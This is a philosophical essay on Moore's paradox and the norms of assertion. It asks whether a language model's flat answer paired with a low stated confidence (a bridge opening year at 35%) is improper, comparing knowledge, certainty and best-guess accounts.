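The limit depends on some assumption about self-knowledge. Without one, a speaker could have credence 0.9 in p and credence 0.6 in the claim that her credence in p is at most 0.35. If she treats the two as independent, her credence in S is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so she thinks S is more likely true than false. If she doesn't, her credence in S must still lie between 0.5 and 0.6. She is wrong about herself, but her credences obey the probability axioms, which don't require self-knowledge.

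People can get into a similar position. *The Explanatory Power of KK* (Fawell 2022) describes a therapist who wrongly tells a philosopher that, judging by his behaviour, he doesn't believe his parents love him. The philosopher does believe it, and even knows it, but he accepts the therapist's claim. He could then sincerely say "My parents love me, but I don't believe that they do", and he would be wrong only about his own belief.

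A further rule could restore the limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes principles about what credence someone should have in a claim, given her current credence and the possibility that she is an unreliable judge. In the simplest case, she trusts her own credence completely, so if she learned it was 0.35, she would give the claim 0.35. Suppose she gives a probability of 0.6 to her credence in p being 0.35 or less. Those cases add at most 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.21 to her credence in p, and the remaining cases add at most 0.4, so her credence in p can't exceed 0.61, which rules out 0.9. Her credence in S can't exceed 0.21. But this rule suits only a speaker who has reason to trust her own credences.

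This matters for language models because their stated confidence may not match their internal confidence. The reply about the bridge isn't a contradiction either way, but a reader can't tell from the reply alone whether the two match. If the model names 1932 in 35 of 100 samples, the stated 35% is accurate and the year is probably wrong. If it names 1932 in 90 of 100 samples, the stated 35% is too low and the year may well be right, so a reader would be mistaken to discount the year because of the number.

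### Does the absurdity begin in thought or in speech?

A sincere speaker says what she thinks, which suggests that a sentence is absurd to say because it is absurd to think. Sydney Shoemaker held that an explanation of why nobody can rationally believe a Moorean sentence also explains why nobody can rationally assert it. The reverse doesn't hold, because a sentence can be absurd to say without being absurd to think. Littlejohn's example is "Nobody is speaking now", which is false whenever someone says it aloud but is not odd to believe.

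Some well-known explanations of why the thought is absurd rely on self-knowledge. Jaakko Hintikka assumed that a person who believes p also believes that she believes it. Anyone who believed "p, but I do not believe that p" would then have contradictory beliefs about whether she believes p. For the commissive version, Jane Heal assumed that a person who thinks she believes something does believe it. Someone who believed "p, but I believe that not-p" would then believe both p and not-p. Littlejohn doubts both assumptions. He imagines thinking that he doesn't believe in ghosts, yet turning down a small sum to spend a night in a graveyard. Such explanations are weakest for a speaker whose reports about itself are unreliable, and a language model may be such a speaker.

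Williams argues that even fully explaining why the thought is absurd would not explain why saying it is absurd. Whether a belief is rational depends on things like evidence and consistency, but an assertion is an action, so its rationality depends on whether it serves the speaker's aims. Suppose a patient has contradictory beliefs and can't shake off either. If he tells his therapist "People are not following me, but I believe that they are", he is describing an irrational state of mind, but telling her is rational because he wants help with it.

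This defence works only for the commissive version. If the patient says "People have stopped following me, but I don't believe that they have", he gives the therapist a reason to think that he has a belief and then cancels that reason. Williams thinks the patient would do better to say that he can't help believing both things. The reply about the bridge is closer to this omissive sentence, but saying "35%" cancels less of the reason than saying "I don't believe it". The person who asked still knows which year to check first and has some idea of how far to trust it.

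The absurdity also depends on the kind of utterance. Williams notes that a Moorean sentence still sounds absurd after the listener learns that the speaker is lying, so an explanation that assumes the speaker is sincere is incomplete. The sentence doesn't sound absurd if the speaker is openly guessing. A quiz contestant who only has to utter the right answer can say that the capital of Thailand is Bangkok and then add that he has no belief about it either way. If a prompt demands a year, a bare "1932. Confidence: 35%" is much more like the contestant's answer than like Moore's sentence. The one-sentence reply is harder to excuse as a guess, because "The bridge opened in 1932" looks like an ordinary statement of fact.

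The example of Louise's lottery ticket also supports treating thought and speech separately. Her belief seems acceptable, but "My ticket will lose, but I don't know that it will" sounds odd. Philosophers who hold that nobody should believe what they don't know would fault the belief too. Even if they are right, they must still explain why the sentence sounds odd, which Fawell treats as a separate task from saying what is wrong with it. Lack of knowledge alone doesn't make a sentence sound odd, since a reasonable but mistaken statement sounds normal.

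The absurdity may not depend on belief at all. Littlejohn reports the philosopher Jack Woods's example, "I promise I'll marry you, but I won't", which Woods explains as a clash between commitments. This approach is attractive for AI replies because we can apply it without settling whether a model has beliefs. But it would count against the reply about the bridge only if "35%" commits the speaker to something that conflicts with "1932". Admitting low confidence doesn't commit anyone to a different year, so the result depends on what a flat assertion requires of the speaker.

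### Can it be reasonable to believe a Moorean sentence?

Williams mentions a case from John Turri in which even the omissive sentence seems sensible. A philosopher who has concluded, with good reasons but wrongly, that beliefs do not exist looks out of the window and says "It is raining, but I do not believe that it is raining". An AI reply such as "The bridge opened in 1932, but I don't have beliefs" would be similar. Philosophers disagree about whether Turri's case is a genuine example of the paradox. Either way, it doesn't apply to the 35% reply, because giving a figure implies that there is some degree of confidence to report.

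Fileva and Brakel (2019), in *Just another article on Moore's paradox, but we don't believe that*, offer more ordinary examples. Luke is visiting the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass platform that extends 70 feet from the rim. He trusts the engineers, has watched many people cross safely, and lets his own children cross, but is too frightened to cross himself. Fileva and Brakel think he can reasonably say "It is safe, but I don't believe it is". His judgement comes from deliberate reasoning, while his doubt comes from a fast, automatic process that reasoning doesn't control. In their view, a person can be rational without being able to overrule such a powerful impression. They say the same about museum visitors who refuse to drink clean water from a brand-new toilet.

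They attach conditions to this defence. Luke can't reverse the sentence and say "It is not safe, but I believe it is", because claims about the world should rest on evidence that other people can share. He must also respond to strong evidence of harm. A patient with anorexia who accepts that he is underweight, but keeps dieting because he can't believe it, is irrational on their account. Luke, however, loses little by not crossing because he has no pressing reason to cross.

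One could reply that Luke does believe the platform is safe and is just afraid. Fileva and Brakel answer that he acts on his doubt by refusing to cross, whereas someone frightened by a monster in a film stays in her seat. That answer isn't convincing on its own, since strong fear can stop people from doing things they believe are safe. In *Speaking Sense*, Gregory (2024) attributes to Nico Silins the view that consciously judging something to be true justifies a person in saying that she believes it. On this view, Luke's judgement would give him a reason to say that he believes the platform is safe, though his refusal to cross might outweigh it.

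Others accept that Luke is in a Moorean state but think it irrational. On Cristina Borgoni's and Brie Gertler's views, his willingness to admit the conflict deserves credit. Fileva and Brakel find this too weak, because a rational person who discovers a contradiction in her beliefs should normally revise them.

Eric Schwitzgebel's work suggests that Luke is somewhere between believing and not believing, because he has some of the dispositions that make up the belief and lacks others. Fileva and Brakel object that this makes him look like someone who is merely unsure. A voter who thinks her candidate will probably win says that she isn't certain, rather than "My candidate will win, but I don't believe it". The objection isn't decisive, because an in-between state can also involve conflict, as in Schwitzgebel's example of a Stoic who argues that death isn't bad but trembles at the thought of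 it.

The bridge example is closer to the voter than to Luke, because the model is simply unsure and has no strong judgement in conflict with an automatic doubt. Luke's defence would fit a model that names 1932 in 90 of 100 samples and then writes "35%", if the year and the number come from separate processes. Even then it would fit only in part, because Luke is excused partly by the fact that almost anyone would be afraid on a glass platform over a canyon, and there is no such standard of normal behaviour for a language model.

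## What rule of assertion does a flat answer with low confidence break?

Most philosophers who study assertion think that a speaker should state outright only what she knows, or only what she is certain of. A speaker who is 35% confident breaks both rules by saying "The bridge opened in 1932", whether or not she adds that figure. A minority think that she may state her best guess even if it is probably wrong. On their view, "1932" and "35%" are each acceptable alone but not together.

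A norm of assertion is a condition a speaker must meet, such as knowing or believing something, before she may assert it. Such norms differ from tact and prudence, since a true and well-supported statement can still be rude. Philosophers infer them from which statements sound odd, how people challenge statements and how they decline to make them. Whether the norms apply to a language model is a separate question, so we first consider a human speaker who gives the bridge reply and whose credences match the example's percentages.

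### Asserting only what one knows

The most influential candidate is Timothy Williamson's knowledge norm: one must assert p only if one knows p. Williamson compares asserting without knowledge to giving an order without the authority to give it. Benton, in *Knowledge is the Norm of Assertion*, defends the norm and uses it to explain why "It is raining, but I do not know it is" sounds wrong. The explanation takes a few steps:

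- To assert "p, but I do not know that p" properly, a speaker must know both halves.
- She must therefore know p, and also know that she does not know p.
- Nobody can know something false, so if she knows that she does not know p, then she does not know p.
- She would have to both know p and not know it, which is impossible.

The sentence can be true, but nobody can assert it without breaking the norm. Asserting Moore's original sentence, which uses "believe", breaks the norm for the same reason if knowing something involves believing it.

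"The bridge opened in 1932, but I am only 35% confident that it did" doesn't mention knowledge, so the argument also needs the premise that nobody knows something they are only 35% confident of. Given that premise, to assert this properly the speaker would have to know that the bridge opened in 1932 while having a level of confidence that rules out knowing it.

The premise is plausible, but some cases seem to count against it. Stanley (2008), in *Knowledge and Certainty*, discusses one from the philosopher Peter Unger. A student in an exam says, without confidence, that the Battle of Hastings was fought in 1066. He remembers the date from his reading, and the examiner judges that he knows it. Perhaps a diffident speaker can know more than her confidence suggests, but this doesn't help the speaker in the bridge example. The student has learnt the right date and underrates his memory, whereas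 she leans only slightly more towards 1932 than towards 1931, so if 1932 is right, she was mostly lucky.

Under the knowledge norm, then, it is the flat answer that breaks the rule. The speaker presumably knows that she is only 35% confident, so she can say that without breaking it. If she left the number out, her reply would sound much better but break the norm just as badly, because she still wouldn't know the year; the number only makes the breach visible. To keep the norm, she has to change the flat answer, for example to "Perhaps it opened in 1932".

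Benton supports the norm with evidence from ordinary conversation as well as odd sentences. People decline to answer "When did the bridge open?" by saying "I don't know", even though the question was about the bridge, not their knowledge. They challenge statements with "How do you know?" and, more aggressively, "You don't know that!" They also hedge when they lack knowledge, and it is strange to say "Perhaps Amia went home early; indeed, I know she did".

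Jonathan Adler gives another argument, based on probability. A speaker says that Miss Scarlett committed the murder or the weapon was a wrench. A hearer replies that the wrench is too heavy for Miss Scarlett, so both can't be true. Everyone takes this as a helpful addition. Yet suppose the speaker was 90% confident in her claim, including a 50% chance that both parts were true. Ruling out "both" leaves her claim with 40 of the remaining 50 percentage points, so her confidence should fall to 80%. It stays the same only if she was already certain of her claim or had already ruled out "both". People seem to treat an assertion as settled once somebody has made it. That fits the knowledge norm, but it would also fit a rule requiring certainty, or a custom of treating assertions as certain for the sake of the conversation.

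Some philosophers defend weaker norms. Matthew Weiner proposes that one should assert only what is true. The speaker in the bridge example follows this norm if the bridge did open in 1932, though by her own estimate the odds are nearly two to one that she is breaking it. Jennifer Lackey proposes that one should assert only what it is reasonable to believe on one's evidence. Benton objects that such norms can't easily explain what is wrong with "It is raining, but I do not know it is", because a person could have good reason to believe both parts.

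### Asserting only what is certain

The knowledge norm has its own trouble explaining why "Dogs bark, but I'm not certain that they do" sounds wrong. The sentence sounds about as bad as "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do", but the norm explains it only if knowledge requires certainty. Stanley argues that it doesn't, since we can say that a cautious expert knows the answer but is only somewhat certain of it. Nor does "Everyone is certain of everything she knows" sound like a truism, as "Everything anyone knows is true" does.

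He therefore proposes that one should assert only what is both subjectively and epistemically certain. A claim is subjectively certain for someone if she has the highest degree of confidence in it. It is epistemically certain for her if she knows it, or is in a position to know it, on evidence that justifies it to the highest degree. Together, these requirements explain the versions of Moore's sentence with "believe", "know" and "certain", and why "Are you sure?" is as natural a challenge as "How do you know?"

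A strict certainty norm would let people assert very little. A speaker who was 99% confident about the bridge couldn't state the year. Vollet, in *Certainty and Assertion*, defends a milder version, on which the standard for "certain" varies with the conversation, as the standard for "tall" does. An assertion has to meet the standard that applies in the conversation where it is made. A passenger whose plane has just landed can tell a friend that it is certain he is on the ground, because he can see the ground through the window. In a philosophy class on scepticism, seeing a table may not make it certain that there is one.

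Vollet requires only epistemic certainty for assertion. If being convinced were enough, a man whose guru had convinced him that he was a cabbage could properly assert that he was one.

Duncan Pritchard thinks that even the milder norm is too demanding. In his example, he is heading for his car in a car park and knows where it is, but he would be unlikely to say yes if his wife asked whether he was certain. Vollet doubts this, and points out that Pritchard could naturally say "Yes, I'm fairly certain" and so stand by his original claim.

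This flexibility helps a speaker whose confidence is high but not complete. In casual conversation, someone who is 95% confident that the bridge opened in 1932 may be certain enough to say so. It doesn't help someone who is 35% confident, because Vollet, though he gives no percentages, holds that certainty requires at least as much justification as knowledge in every context, and a speaker with the example's credences never has that much.

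Defenders of the knowledge norm have another explanation of the sentences about certainty. It starts from "p, but I do not know whether I know that p", an example of what David Sosa called dubious assertions in the title of a 2009 paper. A speaker can know something without knowing that she knows it, so such an assertion may satisfy the knowledge norm. The usual explanation of why it still sounds bad is that it is a fault to act without knowing that one is entitled to. If being certain of p amounts to knowing that one knows p, the same explanation covers "p, but I'm not certain that p".

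Vollet raises several objections to this defence. If a speaker needs to know that she meets the norm, the same reasoning seems to require her to know that she knows this, and so on without end. The extra requirement should also relax when little depends on the answer, but the sentences sound bad even then. The defence could also undermine the knowledge norm itself, because a philosopher who thinks that assertions need only be true could say that someone who asks "How do you know?" is only asking whether the speaker knows that she has met the truth norm. The last objection seems the most serious, because such challenges are a large part of the evidence that assertion requires knowledge.

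A dubious assertion about the bridge would suit someone who remembers 1932 clearly but can't tell whether her memory is reliable. A speaker who is only 35% confident has little reason to wonder whether she knows the year. The dispute between the knowledge and certainty norms therefore matters mainly for replies whose stated confidence is in the nineties. A flat "1932" at 35% is improper under both norms.

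### Believing what is probably false

John Hawthorne, Daniel Rothschild and Levi Spectre argue that belief, in the everyday sense of "think", requires much less confidence than philosophers usually suppose. Mandelkern and Dorst (2022), in *Assertion is Weak*, set out the case with three examples:

- In a fair lottery with 2,000 tickets, Miriam holds one. It is reasonable to think that she will lose, though she might win.
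- John is bringing a takeaway to dinner. His friend Liam gives 55% to Indian food, 25% to Chinese, 15% to Thai and 5% to Italian. If someone asks Liam what he thinks John will bring, he can say "I think he'll bring Indian".
- Claire holds 500 of the 2,000 lottery tickets, and 1,500 colleagues hold one each. To the question "Who do you think will win?", it is natural to answer "I think Claire will win", though her chance is only 25%.

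They add that "Claire will probably win, but it's not as if I think she'll win" is hard to make sense of, but the same sentence with "know" instead of "think" is fine. So finding something probable seems to be nearly the same as thinking it.

By this standard, a speaker at 35% can think the bridge opened in 1932. The case for thinking Claire will win is somewhat stronger, though, because she is 500 times as likely to win as any one of her colleagues, while 1932 leads 1931 by only 35% to 25%. Someone with those credences could just as reasonably say they have no view about the exact year. Mandelkern and Dorst allow for this, since they say nobody is obliged to think Claire will win.

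Mandelkern and Dorst accept that a person can believe "p, but I don't know p", as Louise does about her lottery ticket. If so, the absurdity of the sentence must come from asserting it.

Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre conclude that assertion requires more than belief does. They note that "I think Miriam will lose, but I don't know she'll lose" is fine but becomes odd without "I think". On their view, "I think it opened in 1932, but I'm only 35% confident" is a proper answer, and removing "I think" makes it improper.

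### Asserting a best guess

Mandelkern and Dorst argue that assertion is as weak as belief. They defend five theses, according to which a speaker may sometimes assert p although:

1. her credence in p is less than 1;
2. she does not know p;
3. she is not sure of p;
4. her credence in p is much less than 1;
5. her credence in p is less than 0.5.

"Credence" here means the credence that the speaker's evidence makes rational. They would be content to persuade readers of only some of these claims, but the case of a flat "The bridge opened in 1932" with 35% stated confidence depends on the last one.

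Mandelkern and Dorst's main evidence is that people make such statements all the time. Asked what John will bring, Liam can answer "He'll bring Indian. That's his favorite, after all". Asked who she thinks will win the lottery, a colleague can answer that it will be Claire, who bought 500 tickets. Both answers are about the future, where nobody expects certainty, while the bridge opened in the past. But Mandelkern and Dorst think people also argue flatly about the past, such as who won an election after voting has ended but before anyone has counted the votes.

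One of their examples has numbers very close to those in the bridge case. Ninety-eight people have accepted invitations to a gala, and each has an independent 1% chance of not turning up. The chance that all 98 will come is only about 37%, but "Ninety-eight" is still a good answer to "How many guests will be at the Met Gala this year?" It is even the most likely number, though 97 is almost as likely. The example is less persuasive when applied to the bridge, because a caterer who prepares for 98 guests and gets 97 has hardly been misled, while someone who engraves 1932 on a plaque when the right year is 1931 has a real complaint.

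They also argue from how people ask for and report assertions. "What do you think will happen in the race?" is a normal question, and "Joe will win" is a normal answer. If Liam says that John will bring Indian food, a listener can report that Liam thinks so, but it would be strange to report that Liam is certain. Neither observation is decisive. Someone asked what she thinks may answer with a stronger assertion than the question called for. And because people who know something also think it, "Liam thinks so" would be a safe report whichever norm Liam was following.

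The positive rule that they propose is to say the strongest thing one believes about the question under discussion. They borrow from the philosopher Ben Holguín the idea that to believe something is for one's best guess about the question to entail it. A good guess has to balance accuracy against informativeness. In the bridge example, the main options are:

- "1932", with a credence of 35%;
- "1931 or 1932", with 60%;
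- "1930, 1931 or 1932", with 80%.

A speaker who cares mostly about avoiding mistakes should give the longest list, and one who cares more about being specific can say "1932". "1931" alone is never the best choice, because it is as specific as "1932" but less likely to be right. How much accuracy matters depends on the setting. Mandelkern and Dorst contrast a witness under oath, who shouldn't say whatever she thinks, with a shop assistant whose customer only wants a helpful pointer to the butternut squash. So on their view, "The bridge opened in 1932" at 35% confidence may be a proper answer to a casual question but not in court.

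### "I wouldn't bet my life on it"

If a speaker may assert "1932" at 35%, her assertion can't be improper because it requires knowledge or certainty. Mandelkern and Dorst therefore need another explanation of why it sounds wrong to add the number. They first argue that strong norms can't explain such sentences either, because the list of unacceptable additions is too long. "John'll bring Indian" sounds bad with any of these after it:

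- "but I don't know that he will";
- "but I'm not completely confident that he will";
- "but there's the tiniest chance that he won't";
- "but I wouldn't bet my life that he will".

A norm that explained the whole list would have to forbid people to assert anything they wouldn't bet their lives on. No reasonable norm is that strict, since it would forbid almost everyone to say where a shop keeps its squash. A defender of the knowledge norm could use it to explain only the first item, the sentence with "know", and explain the rest some other way. But that other explanation would probably cover the first item too, and then the first item would no longer be evidence for the knowledge norm.

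Mandelkern and Dorst conclude that assertion requires belief but not certainty. They reject the defence, based on Vollet's flexible standard, that talk of betting one's life might raise the standard for certainty. In another of their parked car examples, Susanne says that her car is around the corner. Someone asks whether she is absolutely, completely certain, and she answers "No, of course not. Still, I stand by what I said". If the question had raised the standard that her assertion had to meet, she could no longer stand by it. If it had raised the standard only for the word "certain", then "My car is around the corner, but I'm not absolutely certain of it" should sound fine, but it doesn't. Susanne couldn't, however, admit that she doesn't even think her car is there and still stand by what she said.

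An alternative proposal, called epistemic posturing, requires a speaker to act as if she is absolutely certain of p, but only while she is asserting p. She doesn't have to be certain. She can therefore assert "The bridge opened in 1932" as a best guess, and "I am only 35% confident that it did" as a report about herself. Joining the two with "but" breaks the rule because she admits her doubt before the assertion is over. Admitting it in a separate utterance doesn't break the rule.

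They find a similar pattern in orders. "Close the door! I don't know if you will" sounds wrong, though no rule requires people to know that others will obey their orders. A kidnap victim can shout "Let me go!" without expecting it to work. A person giving an order seems to have to act as if others will obey it.

Mandelkern and Dorst admit that they don't know why people would follow a rule that requires them to act certain, and they call it a compact description of what they have observed. The missing explanation is a serious gap. The rule also doesn't protect listeners, because a person can act certain about anything. Only the requirement to say what one believes offers some protection, and if belief is as weak as they think, a speaker can meet that requirement with an answer that has a 65% chance of being wrong.

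The difficult cases for strong norms are sentences that admit only a tiny doubt. In the bridge example, "I am only 35% confident" admits enough doubt to be incompatible with knowledge on almost any view. The knowledge norm could therefore still explain why the bridge reply is odd, even if no norm explains why "I wouldn't bet my life on it" sounds wrong.

### Signalling knowledge and needing to have it

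"Assertion requires knowledge" can conflate two claims. One is that a flat statement signals that the speaker knows it is true. The other is that she may make the statement only if she does know. The first could hold without the second, just as a white coat signals medical training whether or not a rule forbids other people to wear one.

Benton accepts both claims and uses the rule to explain the signal, but he notes that other philosophers separate them. Williamson prefers to talk about authority rather than how speakers represent themselves. Peter van Elswyk thinks declarative sentences carry an unspoken "I know" as part of their meaning, so he doesn't need a rule to explain the signal.

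The two claims also need different evidence. "The bridge opened in 1932, but I am only 35% confident that it did" sounds odd because the speaker seems to convey that she knows the year and then to take it back. That oddity is evidence about what a flat answer signals. Evidence about the rule comes from whether anyone may blame her for saying "The bridge opened in 1932."

This gives defenders of strong norms of assertion a reply to Mandelkern and Dorst. These defenders can concede that Liam does nothing blameworthy when he says that John will bring Indian food, either because the norm has exceptions or because Liam has a good excuse for breaking it. His statement may still signal knowledge, and if it does, he undercuts himself by adding "but I don't know that". So a guess can be permissible and still sound wrong when the speaker also admits that it is a guess. Mandelkern and Dorst thought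 strong norms couldn't explain this pattern.

One objection to van Elswyk's version of the signal is that a quiz contestant who has just admitted ignorance can still state a date flatly, but can't put "I know" in front of it. If the flat statement already contained a silent "I know", both should sound equally bad. Defenders of the signal reply that, in their experience, people prefer the contestant to say "My guess is ...", as one would expect if the flat version conveyed too much. The disagreement is partly about how a sentence sounds, and the intuitions of a few philosophers are weak evidence on that.

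What a listener learns from a flat statement depends on whether such statements signal knowledge or speakers are merely acting certain. If they signal knowledge, a speaker who is 35% confident and says only "The bridge opened in 1932" falsely signals that he knows the date, and adding the number corrects this. If speakers merely act certain when they assert things, and listeners understand this, the listener learns only that 1932 is the speaker's best guess, and the number tells her how good a guess it is. In both cases, the reply sounds worse with the number but is more useful to her.

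### A biologist at seven out of ten

Scientists sometimes assert a theory while reporting only modest confidence in it. Fleisher's *Endorsement and Assertion* describes the Oxford evolutionary biologist Greger Larson, who argues that people domesticated dogs twice, in separate places. Larson and his co-authors wrote that genomics and archaeology "reveal" this dual origin. When a journalist asked how confident he was, he answered, "If I was being bold, I'd say it's a 7 out of 10".

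Fleisher thinks that Larson did nothing wrong, and that theories of assertion should count assertions like his as proper. At the edge of research, experts disagree and evidence is thin, so hardly anyone knows that their theory is right. Research still benefits when people defend their theories firmly, because others then have something definite to test and criticise. Fleisher calls these researchers' attitude toward their theories endorsement, and distinguishes it from belief.

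Fleisher still holds researchers' reports of evidence to a high standard. Suppose a biologist makes three claims: a certain DNA result would show that people domesticated dogs twice, she ran the test and got that result, and people therefore domesticated dogs twice. The first and third claims are moves in a debate, and she may make them without knowing that they are true. Her report of the test has to meet a high standard, even in the same conversation, because colleagues will add it to their shared evidence and build on it. Fleisher uses this difference to argue against theories that set a single standard for all the assertions in a conversation.

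An answer to "When did the bridge open?" is much more like the report of the test, because the person asking wants a fact to rely on, not a position to argue against. A historian defending 1932 in a journal against colleagues who favoured 1931 might be in Larson's position, but someone looking up the year for a visitor isn't. Also, if Larson's 7 out of 10 is a probability, he thinks his theory is more likely true than false, and the speaker in the bridge example can't say the same of 1932. Larson also didn't put the theory and the figure into one sentence.

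### The verdicts on the bridge reply

The table shows how each norm applies to a speaker who is 35% confident that the year is 1932 and answers a direct question about it. Stating the 35% is also an assertion, about her own confidence, so the same norm applies to it.

| Norm or account | "The bridge opened in 1932" | "I am only 35% confident that it did" | Both, joined by "but" |
|---|---|---|---|
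| Knowledge norm | Improper, since she does not know the year | Proper if she knows how confident she is | Improper because of the flat half |
| Certainty norm, with a flexible standard | Improper in every context | Proper if the figure is certain enough for the context | Improper because of the flat half |
| Truth norm | Proper only if the bridge opened in 1932 | Proper if the figure is right | Proper if both halves are true, so the oddity needs another explanation |
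| Weak belief norm alone | Proper where a best guess will do | Proper if it is what she believes about herself | Can be proper, so the oddity needs another explanation |
| Weak belief norm with epistemic posturing | Proper where a best guess will do | Proper if it is what she believes about herself | Improper because she stops acting certain partway through |
| Knowledge signal without a knowledge norm | Permissible but misleading | Informative | Odd because the number contradicts the signal |

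## Does it matter that the answer and the number are given separately?

Separating the number from the answer makes the reply sound better. "The bridge opened in 1932, but I am only 35% confident that it did" sounds wrong, while "1932. Confidence: 35%" hardly does. One explanation is that a speaker can't admit doubt while asserting something, though she may do so just before or after. But if a speaker should assert only what she knows, a flat answer given at 35% confidence breaks that norm wherever the number goes.

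### The contestant who has to guess

Mandelkern and Dorst support this explanation with a game show example. The host asks a contestant what year the Seven Years' War started. She says she doesn't know, except that it was in the 1700s. The host tells her that she is out of lifelines and will have to guess, so she says "The war started in 1760". Her guess is wrong, since historians usually date the start to 1756, but that doesn't make it improper. Mandelkern and Dorst find nothing improper about her answer even though everyone watching knows that she doesn't know the year.

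She can also properly admit her ignorance. If the host had asked whether she knew that the war started in 1760, she should have said no. But she can't combine the two and say "The war started in 1760, but I don't know whether it did". The reverse order, "I have no idea when the war started, but the war started in 1760", is also unacceptable.

This is a problem for the view that such sentences sound wrong because the speaker breaks a knowledge norm. The contestant's plain guess breaks that norm just as much, so it should sound equally bad. The sentences also don't sound wrong because her state of mind is irrelevant. She could say "The war started in 1760, and I'm sure of that", and if her certainty is relevant, her uncertainty should be too.

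Putting the doubt in a separate sentence helps. After saying "The war started in 1760", the contestant can add "I don't know if that's right, but it's my best guess!" Mandelkern and Dorst therefore limit epistemic posturing, their rule that a speaker must act certain, to a single assertion. If the rule covered a whole conversation, the contestant would break it by admitting that she is guessing.

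Philosophers who think that flat statements signal knowledge doubt that even a guess can be stated flatly, and they report that everyone they have asked prefers "My guess is that the war started in 1760" to the flat version. People can prefer one wording and still find the other acceptable, but the preference suggests that admitting doubt separately doesn't remove all of the oddity.

Benton and van Elswyk (2020), in *Hedged Assertion*, hold that Moorean sentences also sound paradoxical when their halves are split across a dialogue. For example, it is awkward for someone to say "The bridge opened in 1932" and then, when asked "Do you know that?", to reply "No".

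### Counting acts

A rule about single acts needs a way to count them, and punctuation doesn't provide one. Mandelkern and Dorst discuss the sentence "The war—I'm just guessing here, I don't know—started in 1760", which sounds fine even though the admission falls in the middle. They suggest that the speaker may be asserting only that 1760 is her guess, or that she may be interrupting her assertion to perform a separate act of hedging it. The second explanation is circular if the only reason for counting two acts is that the sentence sounds fine.

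A more independent test, which Mandelkern and Dorst don't propose, is to count the questions the speaker answers. "1932" answers "When did the bridge open?" and "35%" answers "How confident are you?", so a reply with a separate place for each looks like two acts. The test is rough, because a person can answer two questions in one sentence. The one-sentence bridge reply does this, using "but" to join the two answers into a single statement.

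Whether the answer is a full sentence also matters. In a footnote, Mandelkern and Dorst observe that "Joe, but I'm not sure he will" is a fine answer to "Who do you think will win the race?", although "Joe will win, but I'm not sure he will" is not. Separation can't explain the difference, since "but" joins the two parts in both answers. Their explanation is that "Joe" can be short for "I think Joe will win", while the full sentence can't be. Questions about other people show the same difference. If someone asks who Mark thinks will win, "Joe" gives Mark's opinion. But if someone asks what Mark thinks will happen in the race, "Joe will win" sounds like the speaker's own forecast.

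If the question is "When do you think the bridge opened?", a bare "1932" can be read as short for "I think it opened in 1932." That reading is less available if the question is "When did the bridge open?", which has no "think" in it. Yet "1932, but I'm only 35% confident" still sounds tolerable as a reply to the second question, perhaps because people easily take a bare year as a guess.

Applied to the bridge, these observations separate the three flat-low replies:

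- **One sentence:** "The bridge opened in 1932, but I am only 35% confident that it did" is one act containing a full flat sentence, so it sounds wrong.
- **Two fields:** "The bridge opened in 1932. Confidence: 35%" is probably two acts and so avoids the clash. It is less smooth than the contestant's version, because she adds that the year is her best guess and the model leaves the reader to work that out.
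- **Bare:** "1932. Confidence: 35%" is also probably two acts, and it has no full sentence for the number to undercut. It is the least like Moore's sentence.

Defenders of the knowledge norm will still object to the flat sentence in the two-field reply. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg suggests that a hedged statement might count as an assertion "by courtesy" when the speaker can't meet the standard but wants to be cooperative. Benton and van Elswyk reply that a person who announces that she is breaking a rule still breaks it. By the same reasoning, "Confidence: 35%" is a useful admission but doesn't make the flat answer proper.

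### Numbers in other places

Mandelkern and Dorst take all their examples from conversation. Software puts confidence scores in places that have no exact equivalent in conversation, so the following verdicts extend their account by analogy.

Some applications ask a model for a structured record instead of prose, with one field for the year (1932) and another for the confidence (0.35). Whether this counts as one answer or two makes no difference here, because neither field is a sentence and the record as a whole reads as a single estimate. If a program then displays "The bridge opened in 1932" without the confidence, the program's developer is responsible for the flat assertion.

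Suppose the user reads "The bridge opened in 1932", asks in the next turn how confident the model is, and gets "35%". The answer and the number are clearly two separate acts. Two of Mandelkern and Dorst's examples show that a later admission of uncertainty can be harmless or can undo the original claim. Susanne admits that she isn't absolutely certain where her car is but stands by what she said. Catherine says she is sure that John will bring Indian food, but when Ezra asks whether she is certain, she reverses herself by replying "No, of course I'm not certain". A model that writes "It definitely opened in 1932" and later gives 35% has done the same as Catherine, however many turns come between.

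The flat answer is a harder case because it matters whether "35%" amounts to denying knowledge or denying belief, and a speaker can't easily deny belief and still stand by her answer. Labinaz (2022), in *Moorean utterances and the illocutionary dynamics of assertion*, also argues that the belief and knowledge versions of Moore's sentence are absurd in fundamentally different ways, because they violate different kinds of norms. If a best guess can be a belief, the model at 35% may stand by 1932, but if belief requires more than 50% confidence, it has to withdraw the answer. "About 35%, but I stand by what I said" sounds weaker than Susanne's reply. The delay also matters in practice, since the user may already have relied on the year.

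An application might display "35%" in a badge beside the answer. If its developers calculated the figure from repeated samples, the number is their statement and not the model's, so there is no Moorean clash, just as there is none when a user reports the model's low confidence. If the badge repeats a number that the model wrote, however, the number is still the model's, and the case is the same as the two-field reply. Users can't tell which kind of number they are seeing unless the developers label it.

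When the number comes before the answer, as in "Confidence: 35%. The bridge opened in 1932", the reply follows the contestant's order, with the admission first, and readers are warned that the year is a guess. Mandelkern and Dorst give a similar exchange in which Liam says he just doesn't know what John will bring, Mark asks what he thinks, and Liam says "He'll get Indian". It would be mad for Mark to then ask how Liam knows. By analogy, someone who has just read "35%" has little reason to ask the model how it knows the year.

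This order has a drawback for a language model: it writes from left to right, so it states its confidence in an answer it hasn't written yet. In the example, 35% is right if the model then writes 1932, but if it happens to write 1931, the figure should have been 25%.

### Does one prompt make one act?

A sceptic could say that the two-field layout only makes one act look like two. The contestant's admission and her guess respond to separate remarks by the host, whereas the model gives its year and number together in response to one prompt.

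But one request can call for several acts. If a receptionist asks for a name and a date of birth, the visitor makes two statements and can lie about one while telling the truth about the other. The sceptic does better to argue that the prompt's designer wanted the year and the number read together. That may well be true, but then the model's claim is roughly "1932, with 35% confidence", which contains no flat assertion for the number to undercut. The objection therefore applies only to replies whose answer field contains a complete sentence, such as "The bridge opened in 1932", which is hard to read as part of a more cautious claim.

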